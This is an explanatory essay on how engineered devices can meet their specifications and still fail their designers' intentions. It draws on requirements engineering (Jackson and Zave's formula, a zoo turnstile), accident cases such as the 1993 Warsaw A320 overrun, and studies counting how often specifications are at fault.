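# How engineered devices fail to do what their designers intended, and whether AI alignment is a different problem

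## What does it mean for a device to fail its designers?

An engineered device can fail because a part wears out or breaks. It can also fail when every part works, because the behaviour its designers gave it does not produce the result they wanted. *What Went Wrong?*, a collection of process plant accidents by the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, describes a site that relied for firefighting on a water supply whose pressure was normally high enough. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and the site switched to an alternative supply. Then someone shut off the main supply by mistake. The water already in the line stayed under pressure behind the closed valve, so the alarm did not sound.

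Nothing in the alarm had broken. In the chapter *Control*, Kletz observes that it could detect a low pressure, as its designers had asked, but not "that the water supply was unavailable", which is what they wanted it to detect. Presumably the alarm would have sounded once somebody opened a hose and the trapped pressure fell, but by then they would already need the water.

Requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system is for and writing it down, has terms for analyzing such a case. The terms below largely follow *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter.

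- Intention: what the people who commissioned or designed a device wanted it to achieve, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The site wanted water to be there whenever a fire broke out.
- Requirement: a stated condition that the device should bring about in the world around it. For the alarm, staff should hear a warning whenever the main supply cannot deliver water.
- Specification: a description of how the device must behave at its own inputs and outputs. When the pressure at the gauge drops below a set value, the alarm must sound.
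- Environment assumption: a claim about the world that designers take as true whatever the device does, and that links the specification to the requirement (requirements engineers write the link as a short piece of logic). The alarm depended on the assumption that pressure in the line falls whenever the supply fails.
- Implementation: the device as built, here a pressure switch, some wiring and a bell. An implementation error is a departure of the built device from its specification, such as a crossed wire or a programming mistake.
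- Verification: checking that a device meets its specification. An engineer could bleed the pressure off the switch and listen for the bell, and the alarm would pass.
- Validation: checking that a device does the job people want it for, in its real setting. For the alarm, that would have meant closing the supply valve, drawing no water, and noticing the silence.

Kletz quotes no design documents, so the wording of the requirement and the specification is a reconstruction from the story.

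Usage varies from field to field. NASA's systems engineering guidance, *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, defines verification as proof that a product complies with every "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product accomplishes "the intended purpose in the intended environment", with typical users and under realistic conditions. Requirements in NASA's sense include much of what the list above calls a specification, and Easterbrook concedes that many authors, and the professional standard of the time, did not distinguish the two. Easterbrook's own definition of verification is also broader than the one above, because it includes checking, usually on paper, that the specification would satisfy the requirement if the assumptions about the world were true.

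The contrast between the two checks holds despite these differences. If the specification is precise enough, verification is objective, and a machine could in principle carry it out. Easterbrook argues that validation always depends on judgement, because two people may disagree about what is true of the world or what the real requirements are. Validation also depends on what people think to try. An engineer who had never imagined a closed valve with pressure behind it could have tested the alarm on site for a week and concluded that it worked.

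### Where intention and behaviour part

Somebody has to turn the designers' intention into a requirement, the requirement into a specification, and the specification into a working device, which other people then use. Part of the intention can be lost at each of these four steps.

Child-resistant medicine caps show how an intention can be badly turned into a requirement. The US Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970 to protect young children. It called for packaging that children under five would find significantly difficult to open and that was "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". Regulators turned this into pass marks, set out in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995). Testers gave the package to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months. At least 85 percent had to fail to open it within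 five minutes, and at least 80 percent had to still be unable to open it after a demonstration and another five minutes. At least 90 of 100 adults aged 18 to 45 had to open the package and, if it was resealable, close it properly, all within five minutes.

Caps passed this test, but some people left them off at home. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left a child-resistant cap off, 389 had moved the contents to another container and 232 had swapped the cap for an ordinary one. Of these groups, 42, 43 and 59 percent respectively did so because the cap was hard to use. In a separate study of about 2,000 cases of children accidentally swallowing medicines, the cap had been off or loose beforehand on 18 percent of the reclosable containers. Younger adults had trouble with the caps too. Among 800 people aged 18 to 45, the same range as the test panel, between 22 and 64 percent found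 typical caps of the approved kind difficult, depending on the design.

The test measured whether an adult could open and close the package in five minutes, but the designers also needed adults to bother to close it every time. When the commission first voted for a change in January 1995, its chairman, Ann Brown, said that if adults leave the caps off, "we do not achieve the purposes of child-resistant packaging" (CPSC, 1995). The final rule that July replaced the younger panel with adults aged 50 to 70 and added a second trial of one minute, on the reasoning that designs too difficult for older hands would no longer pass. The old requirement had some value, since the commission credited the Act with saving as many as 700 children, but it didn't test whether adults would keep closing the package, which the protection depended on.

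ICI's *Following the Rules Too Literally*, an October 1979 safety newsletter from the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, gives a much older example. The Romans built a gateway every mile along Hadrian's Wall, even where there was a near-sheer drop outside the gate. The wall was meant to control movement across a boundary, but nobody was going to cross there. The newsletter suggests that the rule may have come from someone in Rome who had not foreseen such terrain, and that the builders may have felt bound to follow it.

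A sound requirement can still lose something when engineers translate it into terms a device can act on. People want the lights in a room to stay on while someone is there and go off when the room is empty. An occupancy sensor instead turns the lights off when it has detected no movement for a period the user sets, according to the US Department of Energy's *Wireless Occupancy Sensor Guide* (2019). DiLouie and Marsh (2026), in *How to Choose the Right Occupancy Sensor*, mention a classroom where the lights go out because students are sitting motionless through a test. Movement is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for presence, just as pressure was for available water.

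Part of the trouble in classrooms is poor installation. Most infrared sensors, the common type, can detect a person walking up to about 40 feet away but a moving hand only up to about 15 feet away, so a badly placed one will miss students who are writing. Better placement fixes that, but it doesn't help detect a student who is sitting still and thinking. Installers can't solve this by setting an indefinite delay, because energy codes commonly limit the delay to 20 minutes. Some sensors add a microphone that picks up typing or rustling paper, which helps, although sound is also only a proxy for someone being in the room.

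Industrial plants have the same difficulty, with higher stakes. ICI's *Some Instruments Which Cannot Do What We Want Them to Do*, from January 1979, describes a boiler with a trip, an automatic cut-off, to stop the fuel if the air supply failed. The trip measured the voltage supplied to the air blower's motor. It would have caught a power failure but missed a broken drive belt, a loose impeller or a plastic sheet over the fan inlet, because in all of these the motor would still have voltage but the boiler would have no air. The newsletter advised readers to measure the air flow itself and, in general, to "measure directly the property we wish to know". This is good advice where an instrument for the property exists, as it does for air flow, but there is hardly one for whether a room is empty.

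A proxy can be sound in one setting and useless in another. The ICI newsletter of October 1979 describes a vessel that was kept half full of liquefied petroleum gas, with a high-pressure trip as a last defence against overfilling. Such a trip works when there is nitrogen above the liquid, because the rising liquid compresses the gas and the pressure climbs gradually. In this vessel, the vapour above the liquid would condense as the level rose. The pressure would not change until the vessel was completely full, and then it would rise too fast for even a perfect pressure switch to help. The newsletter suggests that the designer probably did not understand the difference between a gas and a vapour.

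Errors can next enter when the device is built. On 29 February 2024, card payments stopped working for more than ten hours at self-service fuel pumps around New Zealand. The fuel companies told the NZ Herald that their systems had not been programmed for the date. The payment provider also blamed a leap-year glitch in the software, according to The Canberra Times' *Leap year glitch shuts some New Zealand fuel pumps*. Nobody has published the specification, but it probably did not exempt leap days. If it required the pumps to take payment on every date, the program departed from it, and this was an ordinary implementation error. The failure would have looked the same to an outsider at the pump if the specification itself gave a faulty rule for dates, in which case the programmers followed it faithfully and the mistake was made one step earlier.

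Finally, people may use a sound device in a way nobody foresaw. The ICI newsletter of January 1979 reports that a man at one of ICI's overseas companies was using a paper shredder when it caught his tie and pulled his head towards the jaws. He managed to switch it off. The shredder had pulled in what reached it, as designed. Perhaps its designers should have foreseen that a man in a tie would lean over an office machine in the 1970s, in which case this looks more like a missing requirement.

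Surprise is better documented in another ICI case. During a fire at a plant, some of the gas-operated emergency valves failed because water in their control lines had frozen. Two years earlier, a team reviewing the plant for hazards had asked whether the gas feeding those lines could contain water, and had answered no. It later emerged that maintenance crews occasionally had to operate the valves during a shutdown, when there was no gas, and had used water and a hydraulic test pump instead. Nobody at the review or the enquiry into the fire had known this.

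### Breakage and mixed cases

All of these differ from wear and breakage, in which a part stops working as it once did. The October 1979 newsletter describes a case of breakage in which operators flushed a seldom-used pipeline with water and left it for seven months. Frost split the pipe, and it lost five tonnes of oil the next time they used it. A new length of pipe would fix that, but a new pressure switch of the same model would still leave the firefighting alarm silent.

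Here, "specification gap" means only a difference between what people intended and what a device brings about when it fully meets its specification. The silent alarm, the medicine caps, the dark classroom and the shredder are all examples. The split pipe is not, and neither are the fuel pumps if their software departed from its specification. Philosophers disagree about whether a device with a specification gap has "malfunctioned".

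Real accidents seldom involve only one kind of failure. The ICI newsletter of January 1979 describes an ethylene oxide plant in Texas that shut down automatically. A panel light came on, and the operator took it to mean that the oxygen valve had closed. Since the plant was about to restart, he did not close the hand valve as well. Oxygen kept flowing, and the plant blew up.

The oxygen valve stayed open as long as compressed air pressed on its diaphragm. To close it, the control system cut the current to a small solenoid valve, which was supposed to let the air escape. The air could not get out because a wasp's nest had blocked the vent line, but the light showed only that the solenoid had lost its current. The blocked vent was the same kind of failure as wear and breakage, since a part no longer worked as it once had. The light, however, had had a specification gap since it was installed.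 It would also have come on if the solenoid valve had stuck or the oxygen valve had jammed. Clearing out the nest would have repaired the vent, but the light would still have been misleading.

Cases like these raise two questions. How do such failures arise when the designers are competent, the parts work and the device passes its tests? And is AI alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, another instance of the same problem, or one that engineers had not already described?

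## How can a machine meet its specification and still fail at its job?

In the 1990s two software engineers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, explained precisely how a machine can meet its specification without doing what people wanted from it. Zave recalls that they had begun working on formal methods, which describe software in mathematical logic, and felt they couldn't write meaningful specifications until they understood what it meant to refine a requirement into a specification.

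Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, attributes some failures, including those of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, to fairly straightforward programming errors and others to specification gaps. To explain the gaps, he divides the world into the machine to be built and its environment, the part of the world where people will notice the machine's effects. A lift controller's environment includes the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers.

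The machine and its environment interact only through the events and states they share. A lift controller can switch the motor on, and a floor sensor can send it a signal, but the controller plays no part when a passenger gives up waiting and leaves. Customers mostly care about things outside this shared set, such as whether the car stops level with the floor, and the controller can influence those only through how the equipment behaves.

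In Jackson's example, the sensor at a floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the equipment wears and the car coasts for 11 inches instead, the same controller, behaving as before, will leave the car almost three inches too high.

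### The formula

Jackson writes the relationship as

E, S ⊢ R

Here R is the requirement, E is the set of environment assumptions, and S is the specification, which may mention only events and states that the machine shares with the environment. The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce the right side from the left.

R and S express wishes, and E expresses supposed facts. Jackson borrows the grammarians' terms "optative" and "indicative" for these two moods, and he insists on writing down the statements in each mood separately. You can't tell from the wording alone whether "The barrier does not move while it is locked" is a fact about a barrier somebody has already bought or an instruction to whoever is going to build one.

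He also insists that the formula is a deduction. The ⊢ means that R has to follow from E and S with no other knowledge of the environment, so every fact used in the argument must appear in E, where somebody who knows the equipment can dispute it. The similar-looking E ∧ S ⇒ R, or "if E and S are true then R is true", would normally be one more claim about the world. An engineer might believe it because things had usually turned out that way, and would be relying on an unwritten assumption.

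The firefighting alarm with the closed valve shows how demanding this is. Even if we assume that pressure falls whenever the supply fails, the alarm's specification doesn't guarantee that staff hear a warning, because E doesn't include the assumption that anyone is within earshot of the bell. Adding that assumption makes the deduction valid, but the premise about pressure is still false, since the pressure stayed up behind the closed valve. Logic can reveal that the premise about staff is missing, but not that the premise about pressure is false.

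### The zoo turnstile

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the whole argument for a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo has already chosen the mechanism and still needs the software to control it. A visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, and the barrier then keeps turning by itself and gently pushes the visitor in. A lock can stop the barrier from reaching that position. Five kinds of event matter to the argument.

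| Event | What happens | Does the machine share it? | What starts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | A visitor pushes the barrier to the intermediate position | Yes | The visitor |
| Enter | A visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gains entry | No | The visitor |
| Coin | A visitor puts a valid coin in the slot | Yes | The visitor |
| Lock | The turnstile receives a locking signal | Yes | The machine |
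| Unlock | The turnstile receives an unlocking signal | Yes | The machine |

The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. It does not want payments and entries to alternate strictly, because that would be a nuisance for a teacher paying for a whole class. Writing Enter# and Coin# for the number of entries and coins so far, the requirement is that at all times

Enter# ≤ Coin#

A programmer could not implement this requirement as it stands. It mentions Enter, an event that the machine cannot detect. One way to satisfy it would be to make people insert coins, which the machine cannot do. It also describes how things must stand after each event, including future ones, whereas a machine can act only on what has already happened. Jackson and Zave say that a specification may mention only shared events, constrain only events that the machine controls, and set conditions that depend only on the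 past.

They get there by using facts about the barrier. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, because nobody can enter without pushing and the next visitor cannot push until the last one is through. The number of entries is therefore always equal to the number of pushes or one less:

Push# − 1 ≤ Enter# ≤ Push#

If the machine keeps Push# ≤ Coin#, then Enter# ≤ Coin# follows, and the machine's condition no longer mentions entries, which it can't detect. The new condition has to be slightly stricter than the zoo's, because once a visitor has pushed the barrier, nothing can stop the entry or force another coin into the slot.

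The machine does not control pushes either, but it does control the lock. Jackson and Zave rely on another property of the mechanism: if Unlock and Lock signals alternate, starting with Unlock, a push is possible only after an Unlock and before the next Lock. They make no assumption about what happens if the signals come in another order, since the mechanism might ignore the extra signal, jam, or break. So the specification has to require the machine to alternate the signals. This requirement has nothing to do with what the zoo wants and is there only because the engineers don't know how the mechanism would otherwise behave.

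The machine must now lock the barrier when the coins have run out, before the next visitor pushes. Hydraulic damping in the turnstile guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before another push, so the machine has 760 milliseconds from the first push to lock the barrier. Jackson and Zave prefer that it not lock immediately, because another coin may arrive first and make locking unnecessary.

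The zoo's other requirement is that anyone who has paid should be able to enter. Taken literally, no machine could ensure this, because a police cordon or a slow visitor at the front of the queue might be in the way. Jackson and Zave settle for a machine that does not itself prevent the entry. The finished specification is then:

- Send Unlock and Lock signals alternately, starting with Unlock.
- While the barrier is locked and Push# = Coin#, do not unlock it.
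- While the barrier is unlocked and Push# = Coin#, lock it within 760 milliseconds.
- While the barrier is unlocked and Push# < Coin#, do not lock it.
- While the barrier is locked and Push# < Coin#, unlock it within 250 milliseconds.

These five lines are S. E consists of the alternation of pushes and entries, the effect of the lock and the delays from the damping, and R consists of the zoo's two requirements. Jackson and Zave concede that their steps are too informal to be a full proof, but every line of S now refers to something a programmer can count, time or send.

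The derivation also shows exactly where the turnstile could fail. Suppose the damping fluid leaks and a second visitor can push after 500 milliseconds. A program that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but the second visitor gets in free. A mathematical proof that the program satisfied S would still hold.

### The overrun at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died. The official account is *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

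The A320 slowed down on the ground using ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and sharply reduce their lift), thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and wheel brakes. The control system checked whether the aircraft had landed, presumably to keep the spoilers and reversers from operating in the air. It could not sense a landing directly, so it relied on the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels.

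Nobody has published the designers' own reasoning. A reconstruction in Jackson's notation, leaving the wheel brakes aside for a moment, might look like this:

- R: when the pilots have selected the spoilers and reversers, these deploy promptly if the aircraft is on the runway, and do not deploy if it is in the air.
- S: the spoilers extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
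- E: the shock absorbers are compressed when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway, and the same goes for wheels turning faster than 72 knots during a landing.

The wheel brakes depended on wheel speed alone. In its description of the system, the commission wrote that the brakes became available once the wheels on both main gears turned at more than 80 percent of a reference speed calculated by the braking computer, but in its account of the flight it gave the threshold as 72 knots.

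The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind, so they followed Lufthansa's procedure and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

| Seconds after first contact | Event | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main gear touches | 770 | 170 |
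| 3 | Nose gear touches | 1,028 | 164 |
| 4 | Pilots select full reverse thrust | 1,113 | 164 |
| 9 | Left main gear registers contact | 1,525 | 154 |
| 11 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 | 148 |
| 14 | Reversers at full available thrust | 1,900 | 132 |
| 31 | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 | 72 |

The pilot flying tried the wheel brakes immediately after the first contact, found that they did nothing and asked his colleague to help. The brakes began to work about 13 seconds after touchdown. The crew could not override the system to deploy the spoilers or reversers.

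For those first nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway by any ordinary standard, but neither of the conditions in S was true. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 152 knots, roughly the airspeed at first contact, the wings were still producing about 51.5 tonnes of lift for an aircraft of about 59 tonnes. That left 7.3 tonnes on the landing gear, but compressing both shock absorbers took at least 12.6. The spoilers would have removed the lift, but they could not extend until most of it had already gone. Leyman calculated that even with the wings level, the system would have waited about four seconds for the aircraft to slow down enough.

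Wheel speed was no better as a proxy. The runway was covered in water and three of the four main tyres were badly worn, so the tyres aquaplaned, sliding on a film of water without spinning up. In *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, van Lamsweerde repeats Jackson's diagnosis that the design may have rested on a false belief that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway.

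An "if and only if" statement makes two claims, and only one of them failed at Warsaw. The first is that if the gear carries weight and the wheels are spinning, the aircraft is on the ground. This claim held, and it guards against the spoilers opening in the air. The second is that an aircraft on the ground will have weight on both gears or spinning wheels, which was false for nine seconds. Perhaps the designers had thought harder about the first claim because an error there would be much worse.

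The pilots' manual did not clearly distinguish touchdown from the sensors' detection of it. *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, by Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, quotes the manual as giving the condition for the spoilers on landing simply as main landing gear "touch down". Ladkin recommended listing each physical condition separately from its sensor reading, so that "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown" would be different entries.

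The braking logic was only one of the causes of the accident. The Main Commission attributed the accident to incorrect decisions and actions by the crew, and found that the aircraft's design had affected those actions. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The cockpit instruments showed the tailwind, but the tower's wind reports did not, because the tower was receiving its weather data late. The commission judged that the crew could still have abandoned the landing.

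Leyman calculated that under the actual conditions the aircraft would have needed about 3,160 metres to stop, on a runway of 2,800. If one main gear and the nose gear had been enough to trigger the system, as on the later A330 and A340, and nothing else had changed, it would have stopped in about 2,745 metres, just within the runway. Without aquaplaning it would have needed about 2,350 metres, and at the highest airspeed and tailwind that Lufthansa's manual allowed, about 2,225. Any of these changes would have prevented the overrun, and Leyman thought it unhelpful to single one out. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) add that the commission's list of causes omits the condition of the runway surface and the embankment 90 metres beyond the runway. They argue that the overrun might not have killed anyone if the aircraft had had a clear area to slow down in.

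The crew's speed was also partly connected to the design. Leyman estimated that the logic would work up to about 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in windshear, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which cut the margin from eight knots to three. Gusts in that weather could easily use up the remaining margin. The aircraft was about 29 knots too fast as it descended through 50 feet. So E also included an assumption about how pilots would fly, and an airline could make that assumption less reliable by changing its manual.

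### Where the deduction breaks

In the Warsaw case, the argument from E and S to R is valid, but one of the assumptions in E is false. Some assumptions are much safer than others. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes properties that hold because of natural laws from hypotheses that usually hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°C, and from expectations about what people will do. In his example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioning can also raise the engine speed, so on a hot day the handbrake might release when the driver doesn't want to move.

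An assumption can also be true in one place and false in another. Easterbrook describes a door that opens with a password. It keeps strangers out of an office, where people are used to keeping passwords secret. In a care home whose residents forget their passwords and share them with each other, the same door would still meet its specification but give no security.

When an assumption is missing, the requirement does not follow from what is written down, and a careful reader can notice this from the text alone. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) give the example of traffic lights in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, course slides from the University of Waterloo. The specification is that the lights never show green in two crossing directions at once, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The specification guarantees the requirement only if drivers obey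 the lights and their cars work. Writing down these assumptions lets the engineers decide whether to rely on them, though it does not make them true. An alternative in the slides, not meant very seriously, is to have steel walls rise out of the road on red.

Sometimes the assumptions are true and the deduction is valid, so R is met, but R is the wrong requirement. This happened with the medicine caps that adults could open but left off at home. It can also happen with the zoo turnstile. Jackson and Zave define Enter as pushing the barrier fully home, so a boy who climbs over the fence has not entered. Entries still do not exceed coins, but the zoo has a visitor who did not pay. Godfrey and colleagues use a similar turnstile at a city park, but their requirement is that nobody gets into the park without paying, so they have to assume that the fence is too high to jump and too deep to burrow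 under. The same boy would expose a wrong requirement at the zoo and a false assumption at the park, so how the failure is classified depends partly on what the engineers chose to write down. The classification still affects the remedy, because the park's engineers have written down an assumption about the fence and so know to check it, while the zoo's engineers have not.

Finally, the requirement may depend on events that the machine cannot sense, even indirectly. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the controller cannot detect which passenger pressed which button or who has left. Jackson says the customer must change the environment. Giving each passenger a card to swipe might work. The turnstile has a milder form of the problem, because it counts coins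 and pushes but cannot tell people apart. If a teacher pays for thirty children and a stranger slips in among them, the barrier will lock with the thirtieth child outside.

More often, engineers take a condition that they care about but the machine cannot monitor, replace it with one that the machine can monitor, and assume that the two are equivalent. Van Lamsweerde describes this as a standard pattern, and the firefighting alarm, the occupancy sensor and the A320 all fit it. The substitution lets a machine meet a requirement that it otherwise could not, as long as the two conditions really are equivalent.

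### The informal world

To help get E right, Jackson has the engineer write a designation for every basic term in a description, which is a rule for recognising the thing in the world. "Genetic mother" is a better basic term than "mother", which might include stepmothers and adoptive mothers. "Flight" is a poor basic term for an airline's system, since people may disagree about whether a cancelled flight counts, or whether two legs flown by different planes are one flight or two. Take-offs and landings of a particular plane are easier to recognise, and the engineer can define other terms from those.

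Jackson thinks that a missing designation contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. The panel light at the ethylene oxide plant in Texas had the same fault. He suggests that the mistake would have been harder to make if somebody had been required to write down what "valve shut" meant and how to recognise it.

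But he does not claim that designations solve the problem. A programmer can treat a computer as a formal system because its makers built it to behave as its manual describes. A keyboard, for example, has circuits designed to leave no doubt about whether somebody pressed a key. Nobody has engineered the rest of the world this way, so there may be real doubt about whether one car hit another. A new machine can also change people's habits in ways that are hard to predict, and E has to describe the world as it will be after the machine arrives.

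Jackson writes that any general statement about the environment may be "subject to an unlimited number of ...". Even "on the runway" can be unclear. When the A320's right wheels touched down at Warsaw, the wings were still supporting most of its weight, and anyone writing a designation for "landed" would have had to decide whether that counted. Jackson asks only that a designation be good enough for the environment in which the machine will operate during its lifetime. He concedes that the claim that a system will satisfy its requirements cannot be more accurate than the fit between the engineers' terms and the things those terms describe.

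## How did engineers come to blame the specification, and how often is it at fault?

Jackson and Zave defined the specification gap precisely in the 1990s, but engineers had been running into it for decades. In the 1950s the US Air Force made its machines safer mainly by using more reliable parts and by learning from crashes. Learning from accidents was disastrous with ballistic missiles. Four Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet entering service. Investigators traced many of the early missile losses to poor design, operational planning and management.

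In 1962 the Air Force began requiring its missile contractors to treat safety as a separate discipline, called system safety. The Department of Defense issued a general standard for it, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. System safety engineers look for hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed. For example, a silo full of propellant vapour is a hazard even if every valve is working as specified.

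Software engineers reached a similar view separately. In October 1968, about fifty people met in Garmisch, Germany, for a NATO conference on "software engineering", a name the organisers chose to be provocative. They discussed large programs that arrived late, cost too much and did not do what customers needed. The working groups covered the design, production and servicing of software, but none was dedicated to requirements.

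In *Software Requirements: Are They Really a Problem?* (1976), Bell and Thayer, of the American defence contractor TRW, compared the requirements of two very different projects, one of them a missile defence system, and found surprisingly similar problems. They concluded that requirements do not arise naturally and that somebody has to engineer them. Soon afterwards Barry Boehm, also at TRW, gave the field its best-known slogan, which defines verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

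Requirements engineering had its own conferences by the 1990s. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, held a symposium on it in San Diego in January 1993, where the papers included Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems* (1993). Even Tony Hoare, a founder of the mathematical approach to proving programs correct, said in 1996 that failures were "nearly always attributable to inadequate analysis of requirements or inadequate management control". A column on safety certification in *Communications of the ACM* quotes his remarks. By then engineers commonly blamed the specification, but few people had counted how often it was at fault.

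### What people counted

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which industrial control systems failed. They included fatal crushings, amputations, gas releases, an acid spill and the tilting of a drilling rig. HSE assigned each incident a primary cause, and FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the percentage for each cause.

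| Where the primary cause lay | Share | Incidents (calculated from the share) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Kletz put the finding about specification at the head of his chapter *Control*, just above the story of the silent firefighting alarm. But the finding is based on fifteen of 34 incidents, so reclassifying one would change the share attributed to specification by three percentage points. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 60 percent.

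The incidents are not a random sample. HSE says the case studies in *Out of control* (2003), the booklet that contains the analysis, show that "obvious defects could have been prevented", and a gap in a specification illustrates that better than a freak breakdown does. The analysis is also unchanged from the first edition of 1995, so all the incidents are at least thirty years old, although HSE maintains that the findings are still valid.

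Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied the safety-related software errors that testers had found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had put it there, and what flaw in the way people worked had made the mistake likely.

The faults often looked like implementation errors. In 52 percent of the Voyager cases and 47 percent of the Galileo cases, the software had the function it was supposed to have but did not follow the functional requirements. But apart from interface faults, the main human mistake was failing to recognise or understand the requirements, and in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind a requirement was missing. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between the programmers and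 the systems engineers.

Lutz also compared safety-related errors with other errors, which few of these studies do. The safety-related errors came more often from inadequate requirements, while the others came more often from the design phase. A later review described in NASA's magazine *ASK* (2013) traced most of 130 root causes to poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, and not to coding. This agrees with Lutz about coding, but the review grouped requirements and design together, so it doesn't show which was more often at fault.

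In *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, counted about 1,100 such deaths worldwide up to the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. More than 90 percent involved problems in the interaction between people and computers, about 4 percent had physical causes, and about 3 percent, or thirty deaths, came from software errors.

An Iraqi missile killed 28 of those thirty people, all soldiers, in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, after an American Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The Patriot's software made a tiny rounding error in measuring time, and the error grew for as long as the system stayed on. This battery had been running for about 100 hours, longer than Army officials had assumed anyone would run one continuously. MacKenzie reasonably attributes these deaths to software error, but somebody else could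 attribute them to a false assumption about the environment, which would reduce the share of deaths due to software errors from 3 percent to about 0.2 percent.

US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of medical device recalls, however, at first seem to suggest that the specification is rarely at fault. In *Lessons from 342 Medical Device Failures*, Wallace and Kuhn examined 383 software-related recalls from 1983 to 1997 and had enough information to classify the fault in 342. They attributed 43 percent of these to logic and 24 percent to calculation, but only 4 percent to requirements and 3 percent to omissions. None of the failures had killed or seriously injured anyone.

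The 4 percent is probably too low. Wallace and Kuhn had only short descriptions of the failures and no access to the manufacturers. A record might describe a device that misbehaved when two events reached their limits at the same moment. Wallace and Kuhn usually couldn't tell whether the specification had left out this possibility, the designers had not allowed for it, or a programmer had made a mistake, so they classed most such cases as logic faults. If every logic fault had really been a requirements fault, the share for requirements would have been 47 percent. The true share must be somewhere between 4 and 47 percent, and it can't be narrowed down from these records.

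The FDA's study of 3,140 recalls between 1992 and 1998 attributed 242 of them, or 7.7 percent, to faulty software. Of these, 192, or 79 percent, involved defects introduced during later changes to the software, according to the National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). Wallace and Kuhn, whose period overlaps with the FDA's by several years, put only 6 percent in their category for the impact of changes. The FDA recorded when a defect was introduced, whereas Wallace and Kuhn recorded what kind of defect it was. A wrong formula introduced in version two would be a maintenance defect in the FDA's study and a calculation fault in Wallace and Kuhn's, and if the customer asked for that formula, it is also a requirements fault.

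Software's share of recalls has grown since then. A National Academies report puts it at 11.3 percent for 1999 to 2005, and FDAnews reports 24 percent for 2011. MedTech Intelligence's *Trends in Medical Device Recalls*, which covers 2013 to 2018, reports that software had overtaken device design and had been the leading cause of recalls for eleven quarters in a row.

The newest count, MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Medical Device Recalls Decoded*, covers 58,374 recall events from 2002 to June 2026, for devices of every kind. The largest identified root cause is device design, at 13 percent, followed by failures of process control, at 11 percent. These figures don't distinguish devices built to the wrong requirement from devices designed poorly for the right one. Studies that sort failures by component have the same limitation. *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh,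 2013) uses classes such as software, hardware and battery, so software that correctly implements a bad specification would go in the same class as software with a typing mistake.

### Why the figures disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in which failures are recorded. *Computer Bugs in Hospitals* (Thomas and Thimbleby, 2018) compares two collections of voluntary reports. In one Australian state, 99 of 42,616 incidents, or 0.2 percent, were related to computers. In an American collection of 176,409 medication errors, almost 25 percent were. Hospitals in the two countries can hardly have differed by a factor of a hundred. Thomas and Thimbleby suspect that many computer-related errors go unreported because few clinicians are trained to recognise them.

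Many device failures are never reported to the regulator either. The National Research Council cites a 1986 government survey of more than 1,000 medical device failures. Hospitals and manufacturers had reported 1 percent of them to the FDA. Daniel Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, contrasts this with American road deaths, about 40,000 a year at the time, all of which were recorded in a federal database. No agency was responsible for investigating software failures, or even for recording the fatal ones.

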